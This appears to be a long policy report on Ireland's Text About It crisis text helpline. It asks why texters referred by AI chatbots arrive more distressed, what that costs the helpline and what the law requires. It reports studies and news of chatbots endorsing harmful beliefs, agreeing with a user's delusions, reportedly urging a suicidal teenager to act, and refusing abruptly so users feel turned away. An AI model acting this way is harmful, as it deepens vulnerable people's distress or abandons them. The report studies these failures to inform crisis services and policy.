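### Worsening: talking to the chatbot deepens the distress

Chatbots tend to agree with people, which can do harm when someone believes that nobody likes them. In a second 2025 study reported by Science News, clinical psychologists reviewed simulated therapy conversations and found some in which a chatbot had endorsed a harmful belief or made a lonely person feel rejected. The conversations used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now several generations old. Nepal's team cites more recent work in which chatbots still amplified users' vulnerabilities over the course of a conversation, though newer models did so less often.

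If ordinary chatbot use made most people more distressed, they should feel better when they stopped. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

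The people who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. The effect on loneliness was about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the ban ended among the 442 participants who answered the follow-up survey. But going without AI had no significant effect on emotional state or wider psychological well-being, which are closer to what volunteers mean by distress.

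The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night. It gives some support to the delay hypothesis, because 7.7% of the comments from people in the two-week group mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most of this was probably everyday help, such as asking a colleague a question.

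Another trial assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games instead. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness or their relationships with people, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

Studies of people's own chatbot habits are more worrying but harder to interpret. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a four-week study in which the heaviest users became lonelier, spent less time with other people and grew more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. In both cases, people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to the chatbot more.

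Average effects may also hide serious harm to a small share of users. If chatbots made one user in a thousand much worse, a trial of 625 people would probably include one such user or none, and its averages would hardly change. Among 100,000 young users there would be 100 such people, some of whom might contact a crisis helpline. Volunteers could therefore meet several people a month whom a chatbot had harmed, even if the average effect were small or absent.

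Individual accounts suggest that such people exist. McLennan (2025), in *AI chatbots accused of encouraging teen suicide as experts sound alarm*, reports the case of a 26-year-old Australian woman who used ChatGPT in the early stages of psychosis. She said it had agreed with her delusions but had not caused the psychosis, and she later went into hospital. An Australian youth counsellor said an AI companion had urged a suicidal 13-year-old to act on his thoughts, though the journalists could not verify her account. Several families in the United States have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. Even if courts upheld every allegation, the cases would not show how often chatbots do this.

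Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people interact with AI, told Science News that it would be useful to know whether the average teenager is at risk or the upsetting cases are extreme exceptions. A year later there was still no good answer. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research (studies that follow people over time) on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or their likelihood of seeking help.

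### Failed referral: the person feels turned away

Someone who has spent an hour telling a chatbot about their life may not welcome a phone number, because it can sound like a request to talk somewhere else. If they then contact Text About It, they may be hurt by the referral as well as distressed.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. They asked about refusals, in which a chatbot declines to continue with a topic and often recommends professional help. One user compared being refused to losing a friend. A professional said that just giving someone a crisis number could feel as though "the AI is hanging up on them".

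The survey participants also rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 4.07 for long-term effects, almost exactly the midpoint, and 3.49 for short-term effects, or slightly harmful. "Short-term" meant the first minutes or hours after the refusal, when a person following the referral would be texting a volunteer. But the examples came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

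Some users later came to approve of being referred. The man who had felt he was losing a friend decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. The professionals also generally favoured referrals. They knew some people would feel abandoned, but thought it riskier for a chatbot to handle the crisis itself.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) similarly suggests that sudden refusals and scripted crisis messages can cause psychological harm while protecting against physical harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) raises the concern that people may be less willing to seek further help if a chatbot withdraws when they mention suicide.

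If so, many people upset by a referral will never reach the helpline. One respondent in the survey by Ajmani's team became frustrated because the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. Of the people who felt rejected, volunteers would meet only those who texted anyway. Failed referrals may therefore reduce the number of referred texters more than they raise those texters' distress.

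Current chatbots also vary widely in how much they seem to turn people away. In the scripted conversations, most chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal. The default ChatGPT model did so every time, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did so less than 1% of the time. If feeling turned away is an important cause of distress, texters referred by Gemini should arrive more upset than those referred by ChatGPT. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety features of the companies' own apps, so the difference may be smaller for real users.

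### How to tell the explanations apart

All four explanations could apply to the same person. A boy might confide in ChatGPT for a month before telling anyone else, grow more hopeless as it agrees with him, and feel rejected when it finally suggests a helpline. But the explanations predict different patterns among referred texters as a group.

| Explanation | Expected state on arrival | Pattern that would support it |
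|---|---|---|
| Selection | Distressed from the first message, even after one short chat with the chatbot | Average distress falls when companies show helplines to more people |
| Delay | A long-standing problem that few people know about | Distress increases with the time since the texter first told a chatbot, even among light users |
| Worsening | Distress that grew during the chatbot conversations | Heavy users become worse off than light users who were equally distressed at the start |
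| Failed referral | Hurt or angry about the chatbot's reply | Distress falls soon after a person answers, and is greater among people whose chatbot would not keep talking |

Selection is the best starting assumption because it follows from how companies design chatbots to respond to risk. The other three explanations assume that the person would have been better off without the chatbot or with a different reply. Delay seems likely for some people. The evidence on worsening distress suggests that chatbots seriously harm a few people rather than moderately harm many. Feeling turned away is probably common enough to notice but too brief to explain most of the distress.

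### Why calming someone might take longer

Greater severity alone may explain the longer conversations. A volunteer has more to assess when a texter is thinking about suicide, and more to do before both feel the texter is safe. Suppose a severe case takes 60 minutes and any other case takes 40. The average conversation then lasts 46 minutes if 30% of texters are severe cases, and about 52 minutes if 59% are. Referred texters would take longer as a group, even if each calmed down as quickly as any other texter in the same state.

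Texters may also have to repeat their story, since the volunteer has not seen the chatbot conversation. In Jigsaw's figures, a first Live Chat session involved about 30 messages and sessions lasted 53 minutes on average, or roughly one message every 1.8 minutes. At that rate, if retelling the story takes six extra messages, it adds about ten minutes. Some texters will lose less time because they have already worked out what to say or can paste in what they wrote earlier.

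Volunteers might spend some of the extra time convincing texters that they are human. People have already wondered whether Text About It's volunteers are, and the director of the Idaho crisis line felt it necessary to say publicly that young people who contact it always reach a real person, Boise State Public Radio reported. The doubt is understandable because volunteers reflect back what a texter has written and ask gentle questions, as ChatGPT tends to do. A texter who suspects a machine may hold back until convinced otherwise. This is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured how often it happens or how long it takes.

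Volunteers also reply much more slowly than chatbots. Jigsaw's clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to reply. Someone in a panic may take such a long wait for a lack of interest, and become more agitated while the volunteer is still typing. Tibbs and Fitzgerald suggest that even waits of a few minutes can put people off. The 240 people who left the Live Chat queue had waited nearly six minutes on average, compared with two and a half for those who stayed. But impatience should make some people leave early, which would shorten the average conversation.

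Finally, the texter may expect a different kind of help. When Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, it gave her a six-step plan. Volunteers at Text About It don't tell people what to do. They mostly ask questions, and someone used to instant plans may need time to see the point.

Retelling a story, doubting the volunteer and waiting for replies would all make conversations longer, but should rarely lead to an ambulance. More severe distress should produce both longer conversations and more emergency calls. In Casey's article, spunout mentioned the emergency services straight after the longer de-escalation, and its emergency interventions had risen by 30% in the year to May. This suggests that distress has become more severe, at least among texters in general.

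## What do longer conversations cost the helpline, and how can it adapt?

Chatbot referrals probably add little to Text About It's total workload, even if those conversations run much longer than others. They are a bigger problem at night, when a little extra work can leave many more texters waiting.

### The extra work over a year

Over the helpline's first five years, volunteers spent about 21 minutes on each conversation. If chatbots led to 5% of the 52,748 conversations in 2025, and each of these took 50% longer, about 2,640 conversations would have taken an extra 10.7 minutes each, or roughly 470 hours over the year. The 5% and 50% are guesses, since spunout has published neither figure.

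That would be 2.5% more work (5% × 50%), however long a normal conversation is. Volunteers spent 65% of their 137,381 hours on conversations, so the helpline would need about 725 extra hours of shifts. Three or four people volunteering four hours a week could cover them. By the same method, the 9.4% growth in conversations in 2025 added about 1,600 hours of conversation.

A more pessimistic guess is that chatbots send 20% of texters and that their conversations take twice as long, which would give volunteers 20% more work. If conversations with all texters became just 10% longer, that would add about 1,900 hours, four times as much as in the first example.

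The 21-minute average may be too low because it counts only volunteers' hours, while staff took some of the 250,000 conversations. When the service launched in 2020, paid staff covered most of the hours between 1am and 7am, according to The Irish Times' *Crisis Text Line launches 24-hour mental health service*. Just under a fifth of conversations take place in those hours. If staff took all of them, the volunteers' average would be about 26 minutes.

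Volunteers can also hold several conversations at the same time. In spunout's *My experience volunteering with Text About It*, a volunteer describes handling three at once, including one in which the team had to send an ambulance. The volunteer stayed calm but said that conversation needed more attention.

If a distressed texter needs a volunteer's full attention, the volunteer's work rises faster than the length of the conversation. If volunteers normally hold two 50-minute conversations at once, each conversation takes 25 minutes of work. A 75-minute conversation with the volunteer's full attention takes three times as much work, though it is only 50% longer. If 5% of conversations were like that, they would add 10% to the total work, compared with 2.5% if volunteers could still hold two at once.

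### Why the effect is larger at night

A volunteer on spunout's site says that some shifts have no conversations, while others have five or more. The helpline can't use a volunteer's spare time at 7am to help someone who texts at 11pm.

If the five-year pattern still holds, about 12 people an hour text between 10pm and midnight. At 50 minutes each, an average of ten conversations are in progress at once. Suppose seven volunteers are on shift and each can hold two, so there is room for 14. The standard formula for waiting times in call centres (Erlang C) then gives these results:

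| Situation | Texters who wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 12% |
| 5% of conversations last half as long again | 14% |
| Every conversation lasts 10% longer | 23% |
| Normal conversations, but one volunteer is missing | 37% |

The staffing numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that texters arrive at random and never give up. But the pattern holds for any service close to full. When all 14 places are taken, one long conversation delays everyone in the queue. A 10% rise in work can therefore nearly double the number of long waits. An eighth volunteer would more than offset that increase, cutting the share of long waits to about 7%.

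Over the five years to June 2025, 86% of texters reached a volunteer in under five minutes. The goal in 2020 was 100%. At 2025 volumes, the remaining 14% would be about 20 people a day. The 86% is an average for all hours, so the figure for late on a Sunday is probably lower. It also predates most of the increase in emergencies that spunout reported this year.

### How much volunteers and supervisors can take on

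The helpline may have fewer volunteers than it started with. The Irish Times reported about 300 at launch, and spunout reported 160 in December 2025. The two counts may use different definitions of a volunteer, but a drop of that size would affect the helpline more than chatbots are likely to have.

If 160 people each volunteer four hours a week, about four are on shift at any given time, so the helpline has to concentrate them between 8pm and 4am, when half of all conversations take place. Crisis Text Line Ireland's *50808 Crisis Volunteer Application*, from when the service had an earlier name, asked for a weekly four-hour shift, with at least one a month during those hours. If everyone did only the minimum, less than a quarter of shifts would be at night. Asking for two night shifts a month might shorten queues more than a general recruitment drive, though some volunteers might leave.

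New volunteers take time to reach full capacity. They need police vetting, and their training at one time took six weeks. In The Mighty's *What It's Like to Volunteer for the UK's First Free Crisis Text* (2019), a Shout volunteer describes being limited to one conversation at a time at first and monitored more closely by the supervisor. If Text About It does the same, a new volunteer initially handles half as many conversations as one who can hold two at once, and needs more of a supervisor's time.

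In a parliamentary question that the HSE answered in January 2026, Brian Stanley asked for the average and maximum number of conversations a counsellor may hold at once, and for the evidence behind those limits. In another that the HSE answered that month, he asked what qualifications the service requires and what share of staff and volunteers hold accredited ones. One volunteer in spunout's May review said she liked that people could help without studying psychology first. The service therefore relies heavily on its clinical supervisors, whom volunteers can contact at any hour, according to The Echo's *Cork text service volunteer says gambling, housing and loneliness are main issues*.

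The helpline may run short of supervisors before it runs short of volunteers. Emergency interventions averaged 1.6 a day over the five years and have been rising. A supervisor who is arranging an ambulance has less time to watch other conversations, and recruiting more volunteers makes this worse unless the helpline also adds supervisors.

The helpline could also ask about suicidal thoughts sooner when a texter says a chatbot sent them, since chatbots mostly suggest helplines when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. In 2020, the helpline's software reminded volunteers to ask at the 20-minute mark if they hadn't already. Volunteers may well ask these texters sooner already.

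A stricter time limit would free up volunteers, but it could also end conversations abruptly. Crisis Text Line's *Impact of Online Crisis Volunteers 2024* (2024) describes Shout as providing the same kind of service as spunout. Shout limits conversations to about 45 to 60 minutes because of high demand, and its *Case study 1* reports that abrupt endings are one of texters' most common complaints.

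Shout found that volunteers often mentioned the limit only shortly before closing the conversation. Some also pushed links on texters to get out of a difficult exchange. Shout now encourages volunteers to explain the limit at the start and to say that they will close the conversation if the texter stops replying. This seems especially useful for chatbot users, who are used to leaving a conversation for an hour and picking it up again. Someone who already felt dismissed by a chatbot could take a sudden ending from a volunteer very badly.

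### Showing that a person is answering

The best-known complaint about Text About It also concerned the end of a conversation. It came from the woman who told the radio station Newstalk that an AI seemed to have answered her friend. Wilson (2025), in *Messages from SpunOut to man in crisis 'seemed AI generated'*, reports that the friend, who has bipolar disorder and complex PTSD, had texted from a train, where he had no privacy for a call.

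He wrote that he felt like a horrible person and had plans for January, which his team knew about. The closing message praised his strength and said he seemed content with the plan and the peace it would bring. The quoted messages don't make clear whether he meant treatment, which would make the closing message clumsy, or suicide, which would make it dangerous.

Besides insisting that people hold all the conversations, spunout told The Journal that it regularly reviews whether volunteers follow its protocols.

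A person could easily have written that message. Volunteers follow a structured model and can draw on sample messages, so some replies will sound generic. The friend also received two messages that appeared to be automated, one saying that the volunteer had ended the chat and one asking for feedback. When these arrive in the same thread as the volunteer's own words, a texter might understandably think a machine wrote everything.

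This matters more now that chatbots are sending people to the helpline, because the referral is meant to get them to a human and loses much of its value if they believe they have reached another chatbot. A volunteer can't prove otherwise by text, since ChatGPT can also write warmly, make typing mistakes and say it is a person, so the texter has to trust the organisation.

A specific public promise about AI use could help. The director of Idaho's crisis line told Boise State Public Radio that it does not use AI to directly support people by phone, text or chat, which still allows AI in training or paperwork. Text About It could make a similar promise in its first automated message and say which messages are automatic. The promise would have to be accurate, because texters who later learned of an undisclosed tool would have good reason to feel misled.

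Child Helpline International gives similar advice in its July 2026 guidelines. It reports that many children now ask whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot, and tells helplines to be ready to answer directly and honestly. It also wants helplines to be open about their own use of AI.

### Asking about chatbots

Under the guidelines, when a young person has been confiding in a chatbot, counsellors should also ask about it without shaming them and try to understand why they chose AI over a person. Someone whose family is hostile to their sexuality, for example, may have had good reasons.

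Child Helpline International also wants counsellors to recognise dependence on AI. Signs include talking to a chatbot for hours, being unable to sleep without it, and saying it is the only one who understands. The counsellor should accept that the experience matters to the young person, ask what the chatbot gives them that they don't get elsewhere, and gently suggest alternatives.

Some of the advice is harder to follow in a non-judgmental tone. One suggested explanation is that chatbots are designed to keep conversations going and are "not truly listening". A girl who texted because ChatGPT urged her to may find that unconvincing, or feel foolish for having trusted it. It would probably be better to tell her that contacting the helpline was a good decision, and explain chatbots another time.

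These steps also take time. Adding three minutes to every 50-minute conversation to ask about AI and note the answers would increase volunteers' work by 6%, more than twice the 2.5% in the first example. For most texters, one short question should be enough, and Child Helpline International recommends keeping records only as necessary. If a chatbot gave harmful instructions, the helpline needs more detail. The guidelines recommend having a designated staff member and a clear procedure for reporting such cases to the company or the police.

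Recording which texters were referred by chatbots can take much less work. Spunout could add "AI chatbot" to the survey it already sends after conversations, which would take none of its volunteers' time. Volunteers could also tick a box whenever a texter mentions being referred by a chatbot, which would catch some of the people who never fill in the survey. Even incomplete records would help Spunout decide whether it needs more people at 11pm or at 3am, if they included the time of each conversation.

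### Paying for it

In the May review, spunout asked for sustained multi-year funding, which it said would help with long-term planning and keeping a stable workforce, but it did not name a sum. It also asked for support to turn its data into insights for policymakers, and for investment in reaching underserved groups.

The case for multi-year funding is fairly strong regardless of chatbots. It takes time to recruit and train volunteers, and experienced clinical staff are more likely to stay if their jobs don't depend on next year's budget. Adding one paid person from 8pm to 2am every night would take 42 hours of work a week, slightly more than a full-time job. Spunout also has to plan for people who return. It told Newstalk that it had held 50,282 conversations with 26,270 people, presumably so far in 2025. That is an average of nearly two each, so a new texter may bring more than one conversation.

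The overall growth in conversations and the rise in emergencies are better reasons to increase the helpline's budget than chatbot referrals are. The HSE paid €900,000 a year for the service when it launched. If costs had risen in line with workload, 2.5% more work would have added €22,500 a year, probably less than one clinical supervisor's salary.

Spunout has an interest in showing high demand, but that doesn't make its account false. The HSE runs the National Ambulance Service, so it could check part of the account by comparing spunout's count of emergency interventions with the service's recorded call-outs.

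## What are chatbot makers doing about the handover, and what does the law ask of them?

Chatbot companies mostly show users a helpline and leave them to make contact. OpenAI also lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems at serious risk. No major general-purpose chatbot appears to connect people directly to a human helper. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but it does not specifically require them to suggest a helpline to a suicidal teenager.

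| Design | Who offers it | What the user has to do | What the other person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Contact the helpline alone | Only what the user writes |
| Alerting a chosen person | OpenAI, for adults | Name a contact in advance, who has to accept | That suicide came up, with no transcript |
| Warm handover | Apparently no major general-purpose chatbot | Accept the offer | Nothing, or a summary of the chat |

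### Showing a number or connecting the person

Showing a helpline number has almost no effect on the user's privacy. They decide whether to get in touch and what to write, and they can ignore the suggestion if the chatbot has misread them. But a distressed person has to make contact on their own, and many won't.

A warm handover would do some of that work. The user could accept an offer of help and chat with a volunteer in the same window, and the volunteer might receive a short summary of what the user had told the chatbot. Facebook tried something similar in 2017, when it let users contact crisis services, including Crisis Text Line, through Messenger. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but the feature it launched in May 2026 alerts a friend or relative instead.

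The summary is the hardest part to get right. A note that someone has talked about suicide is health data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects more strictly than most personal information. A company would normally need the user's explicit consent to pass it on, and someone in a crisis may agree without thinking about who will read it. The summary could also be wrong, which matters because a volunteer who reads that a texter "has a plan" will start the conversation differently. Letting the user edit the summary before sending it would help with both problems. Alternatively, the chatbot could help the user write their first message to the helpline.

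If the handover included a name or account details, the helpline would no longer be anonymous, which is why some people choose it.

The helpline would also need enough volunteers. Suppose 500,000 people in Ireland use ChatGPT in a week and 1.1% of them are shown a helpline, roughly the share in the earlier example of an imperfect detector. If 2% of those 5,500 people text, the helpline gets 110 conversations. If a warm handover raises that to 10%, it gets 550. The extra 440 would be a lot for a service that has about 1,000 conversations a week. Most of these people would not be suicidal. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company should ask the helpline before building such a feature. The HSE could also reasonably ask the company to help pay for it.

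### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. An adult user can name one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, and OpenAI tries to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message explaining that self-harm came up and asking them to check in.

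The review should prevent many false alarms, but strangers at OpenAI may read the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, this review happens only if the user has received the warning. Warning the user is fairer than alerting someone in secret, but it also gives the user a reason to stop typing, and a student who dreads worrying his mother may learn which words to avoid.

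Some mistakes will get through, and a contact could receive a frightening message about a friend who was only writing a song. The contact also has no training. OpenAI's sample message advises anyone worried about immediate safety to call the emergency services or a crisis helpline, so Text About It could hear from the contact.

Trusted Contact is also slower than a helpline. The review alone may take an hour, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service, and ChatGPT still shows helplines to people who have set it up.

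Many of the young people spunout is worried about can't use the feature because they are under 18. OpenAI doesn't enable it in ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, so students can't use it when they confide in ChatGPT through a college account.

### Users who were never told about it

The feature does nothing for someone who hasn't set it up. In September 2026 NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never seen a message about it. A producer who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and the sign-up process didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. It corrected itself only when told that the feature was OpenAI's.

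This was a test by a handful of journalists, so it can't show how many users have heard of Trusted Contact. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. She said the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. OpenAI was still working out when and how to offer it.

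By then it may be too late to help much, because the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. An online service could easily do that at sign-up, just as a doctor's surgery asks for an emergency contact.

The experts NPR consulted saw some value in the idea. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who helps run peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, held focus groups with them earlier in the year, and they wanted a way to name someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already had human support and knew how much it could help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She doubted that a chatbot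 could overcome that belief, and wanted research on the feature's effects before believing it saved lives.

The people most in need of a contact may be the least able to name one, since some of them have nobody to ask.

### Alerts to parents

OpenAI offers alerts to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Its *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) asks European lawmakers to make these alerts the default for linked accounts when a teenager expresses suicidal intent.

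A default alert would cover teenagers who would never set one up themselves. But it could make matters worse for a girl whose distress is about her father, if he gets the message. A helpline would usually be safer for her, because her family need not know.

### Working with crisis services

Companies' arrangements with crisis services mostly concern directories and advice. ThroughLine supplies helpline details to several chatbot makers, and Samaritans advises online platforms on how their chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm. In August 2026 Crisis Text Line joined the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, to help write safety standards for AI products. The institute expects to publish the first standards in late 2026 or early 2027, and plans to test products against the way young people actually signal distress. Such testing could be more useful for referrals than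 another test with explicit statements, which chatbots already recognise fairly well.

Under a partnership with OpenAI, Telefono Azzurro, an Italian helpline for children, is itself using AI in its support services. OpenAI says this will make the helpline more responsive while keeping human care central. It may help with workload, but Text About It would need to explain a similar tool carefully, because some texters already suspect they are talking to a machine.

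### What Irish politicians and youth groups want

The Oireachtas children's committee published its report on technology and social media in October 2026, a week before spunout's account appeared. Of its 45 recommendations, those covered in The Irish Times' *Addictive online features should be disabled by default* (2026) are mainly about social media, and none of these is specifically about chatbots. The committee wants the law to require addictive features such as infinite scroll to be off by default, and thinks children under 13 should not have traditional social media accounts. It doubts that a ban for under-16s would be enough by itself.

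The Joint Committee on Children and Equality's *Report on Technology, Social Media and Children* (2026) has no chapter on risks from AI, though the committee's chair, Keira Keogh, says it heard about them. Its proposals could still affect chatbots indirectly. The committee wants a mandatory age rating for all digital products and services, based on the risk they pose to children's development. This would presumably cover ChatGPT. The committee also welcomed the EU's proposed KIDS Act, which includes rules for chatbots.

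A separate Oireachtas committee deals with AI. Brennan (2026) reported in *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* that the committee was finalising its third interim report in mid-October, amid claims that some members had tried to weaken it. Spunout was among the organisations due to give evidence to this committee in September 2025.

At that hearing, Reuban Murray, the National Youth Council of Ireland's AI project officer, said that chatbots "specifically designed to interact with young people" should count as high-risk under the AI Act, according to RTÉ's *Teenagers call on politicians to do more to protect children from AI*. Companies that make high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout a product's life, keep records and allow for human oversight.

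As worded, Murray's proposal would cover a wellbeing chatbot for schools but probably not ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, whose makers didn't design them specifically for young people. If spunout is right about which chatbots are sending it texters, most of those texters have probably been using one the proposal wouldn't cover.

### What EU law requires today

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious from the context. In The Irish Times' *Children are turning to AI for advice* (2026), CyberSafeKids described this as the only regulatory obligation and objected that the Act treats chatbots as "limited risk".

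That overlooks Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities due to their age, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used a lonely boy's attachment to keep him from seeking help might break this rule, but one that responded kindly and never mentioned a helpline almost certainly wouldn't.

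Article 5 is also hard to apply. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) says that it is unclear what counts as manipulation and that the test of "significant harm" often leaves out psychological harm. The Act's introductory text does mention harm to psychological health, so the difficulty may lie more in proving that a chatbot caused such harm.

Other EU laws apply to parts of the conversation. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to keep them safe. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a platform with a built-in chatbot shouldn't switch it on automatically or encourage minors to use it. The guidelines are not binding, and they fit a chatbot inside a social network better than one with its own app. The GDPR limits what companies may do with a user's messages. Italy's data protection authority used it against the companion chatbot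 Replika in April 2025, partly over weak age checks, according to *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (Zarkos, 2026).

None of this sets a rule for what a chatbot should do when a child is suicidal. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service in May that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed one on 17 September 2026. Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act would cover both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use, so a company couldn't escape it by calling its product an assistant. Companies would have to:

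- avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent
- test for risks to minors' mental and physical health before release, and add safeguards
- monitor harm afterwards and respond to serious incidents, with an exemption for small firms
- give children under 13 access only through controls held by a parent or guardian.

The last rule would have a large effect. CyberSafeKids found that 55% of the children aged 8 to 12 it surveyed this year used AI chatbots, up from 5% in 2024.

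Companies that break the proposed EU rules on chatbots could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. The European Parliament and national governments must still agree to the proposal and may change it. Most of it would apply only six months after it takes effect, so it won't help anyone who texts the helpline this winter.

Neither Zarkos nor National Law Review describes a specific duty to refer minors to a helpline. A regulator could perhaps treat referral as one of the safeguards that companies must add after testing, but companies would have considerable freedom to decide what was appropriate.

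The rule on emotional dependence would be hard to apply. Zarkos describes an experiment in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared two styles of chatbot reply. The adolescents found the more personal style closer and more trustworthy. Those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer family relationships. This suggests that the young people most in need of comfort may be the most drawn to the features the law would restrict, though the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot caused their problems or that dependence would follow.

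Article 14 would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) warns that if a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day, a chatbot that has forgotten the conversation could miss the danger. The proposal therefore allows an exception where memory is necessary for the child's safety. OpenAI's safety summaries would presumably need to rely on this exception. A cautious company might read it narrowly and let its chatbot remember too little.

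### The gap in UK law

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another. In its February briefing, Samaritans argued that this leaves some chatbots out, because they may answer without searching the internet. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told MPs in December 2025 that she understood not all chatbots were covered. Samaritans wanted the government to say which chatbots the Act covered, bring all chatbots under it, and have Ofcom, the regulator, publish guidance that addresses suicide and self-harm.

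The government confirmed this gap in March, when Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act doesn't regulate services that draw answers only from their own model and have no content-sharing functions. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers make regulations to cover such services.

This would meet only part of Samaritans' request. The power concerns illegal content, which includes encouraging someone to take their own life. Regulations made under it could punish a chatbot's maker for illegal replies without requiring helpful ones, such as referrals. Critics also dislike how much ministers could change by themselves. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reported in April that Parliament could accept or reject the new rules but not amend them.

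In June the government also announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay (2026) objects in *Intimate Functionality* that these teenagers mostly use ChatGPT, and as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. Teenagers who confide in ChatGPT are the more important group for a helpline, and the ban would do little for those who regularly tell it they can't cope.

### Places that already require referrals

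California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made, and the office will publish the data.

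These figures will count the notices that chatbots showed, not the people who contacted a helpline, but the public in Ireland can't see either number. It is debatable whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under the law. Virginia's legislative advisers on technology consider the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots unhelpful, because people use both for companionship. In the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *AI Chatbots: Companionship & Minors* (2026), they counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July.

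Australia's industry codes also require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that the country's online safety regulator examined Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that most of them did not refer users to suitable support when conversations turned to suicide or self-harm. The companies' answers probably describe their services before the codes took effect, so the finding is better evidence of what companies do without this requirement than of whether the requirement works.

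### Could strict duties backfire?

A company that faces a large fine for missing a suicidal teenager, and no penalty for an unnecessary referral, has an incentive to refer almost everyone. California's law strengthens that incentive by letting people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company could also stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all. Text About It could then get more texters who don't need it, and some who feel rejected by the chatbot.

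Nobody seems to have measured whether these laws have had this effect. But models respond differently after a user declines help, which suggests that companies can make a chatbot too cautious without any law. Withdrawing a chatbot has risks too. Samaritans believes that emotionally responsive companions shouldn't be available to minors, but it also warns of large-scale psychological harm if people who have become attached to a chatbot suddenly lose it.

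In its blueprint, OpenAI asks European lawmakers to require "proportionate" support, including directing minors to helplines when a system identifies distress. But it objects to uniform, prescriptive rules. For example, it would let parents turn memory off, while the Commission wants memory off by default. OpenAI already shows helplines, so a legal duty to do so would require little change from it and might be harder for smaller rivals to meet.

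Leaving the matter to companies is hard to defend after the experience with social media. Virginia's advisers concluded that voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media, and that waiting for conclusive science would mean acting too late. They also acknowledged that the proposed remedies for chatbots were untested, and recommended reviewing the effects of any new law.

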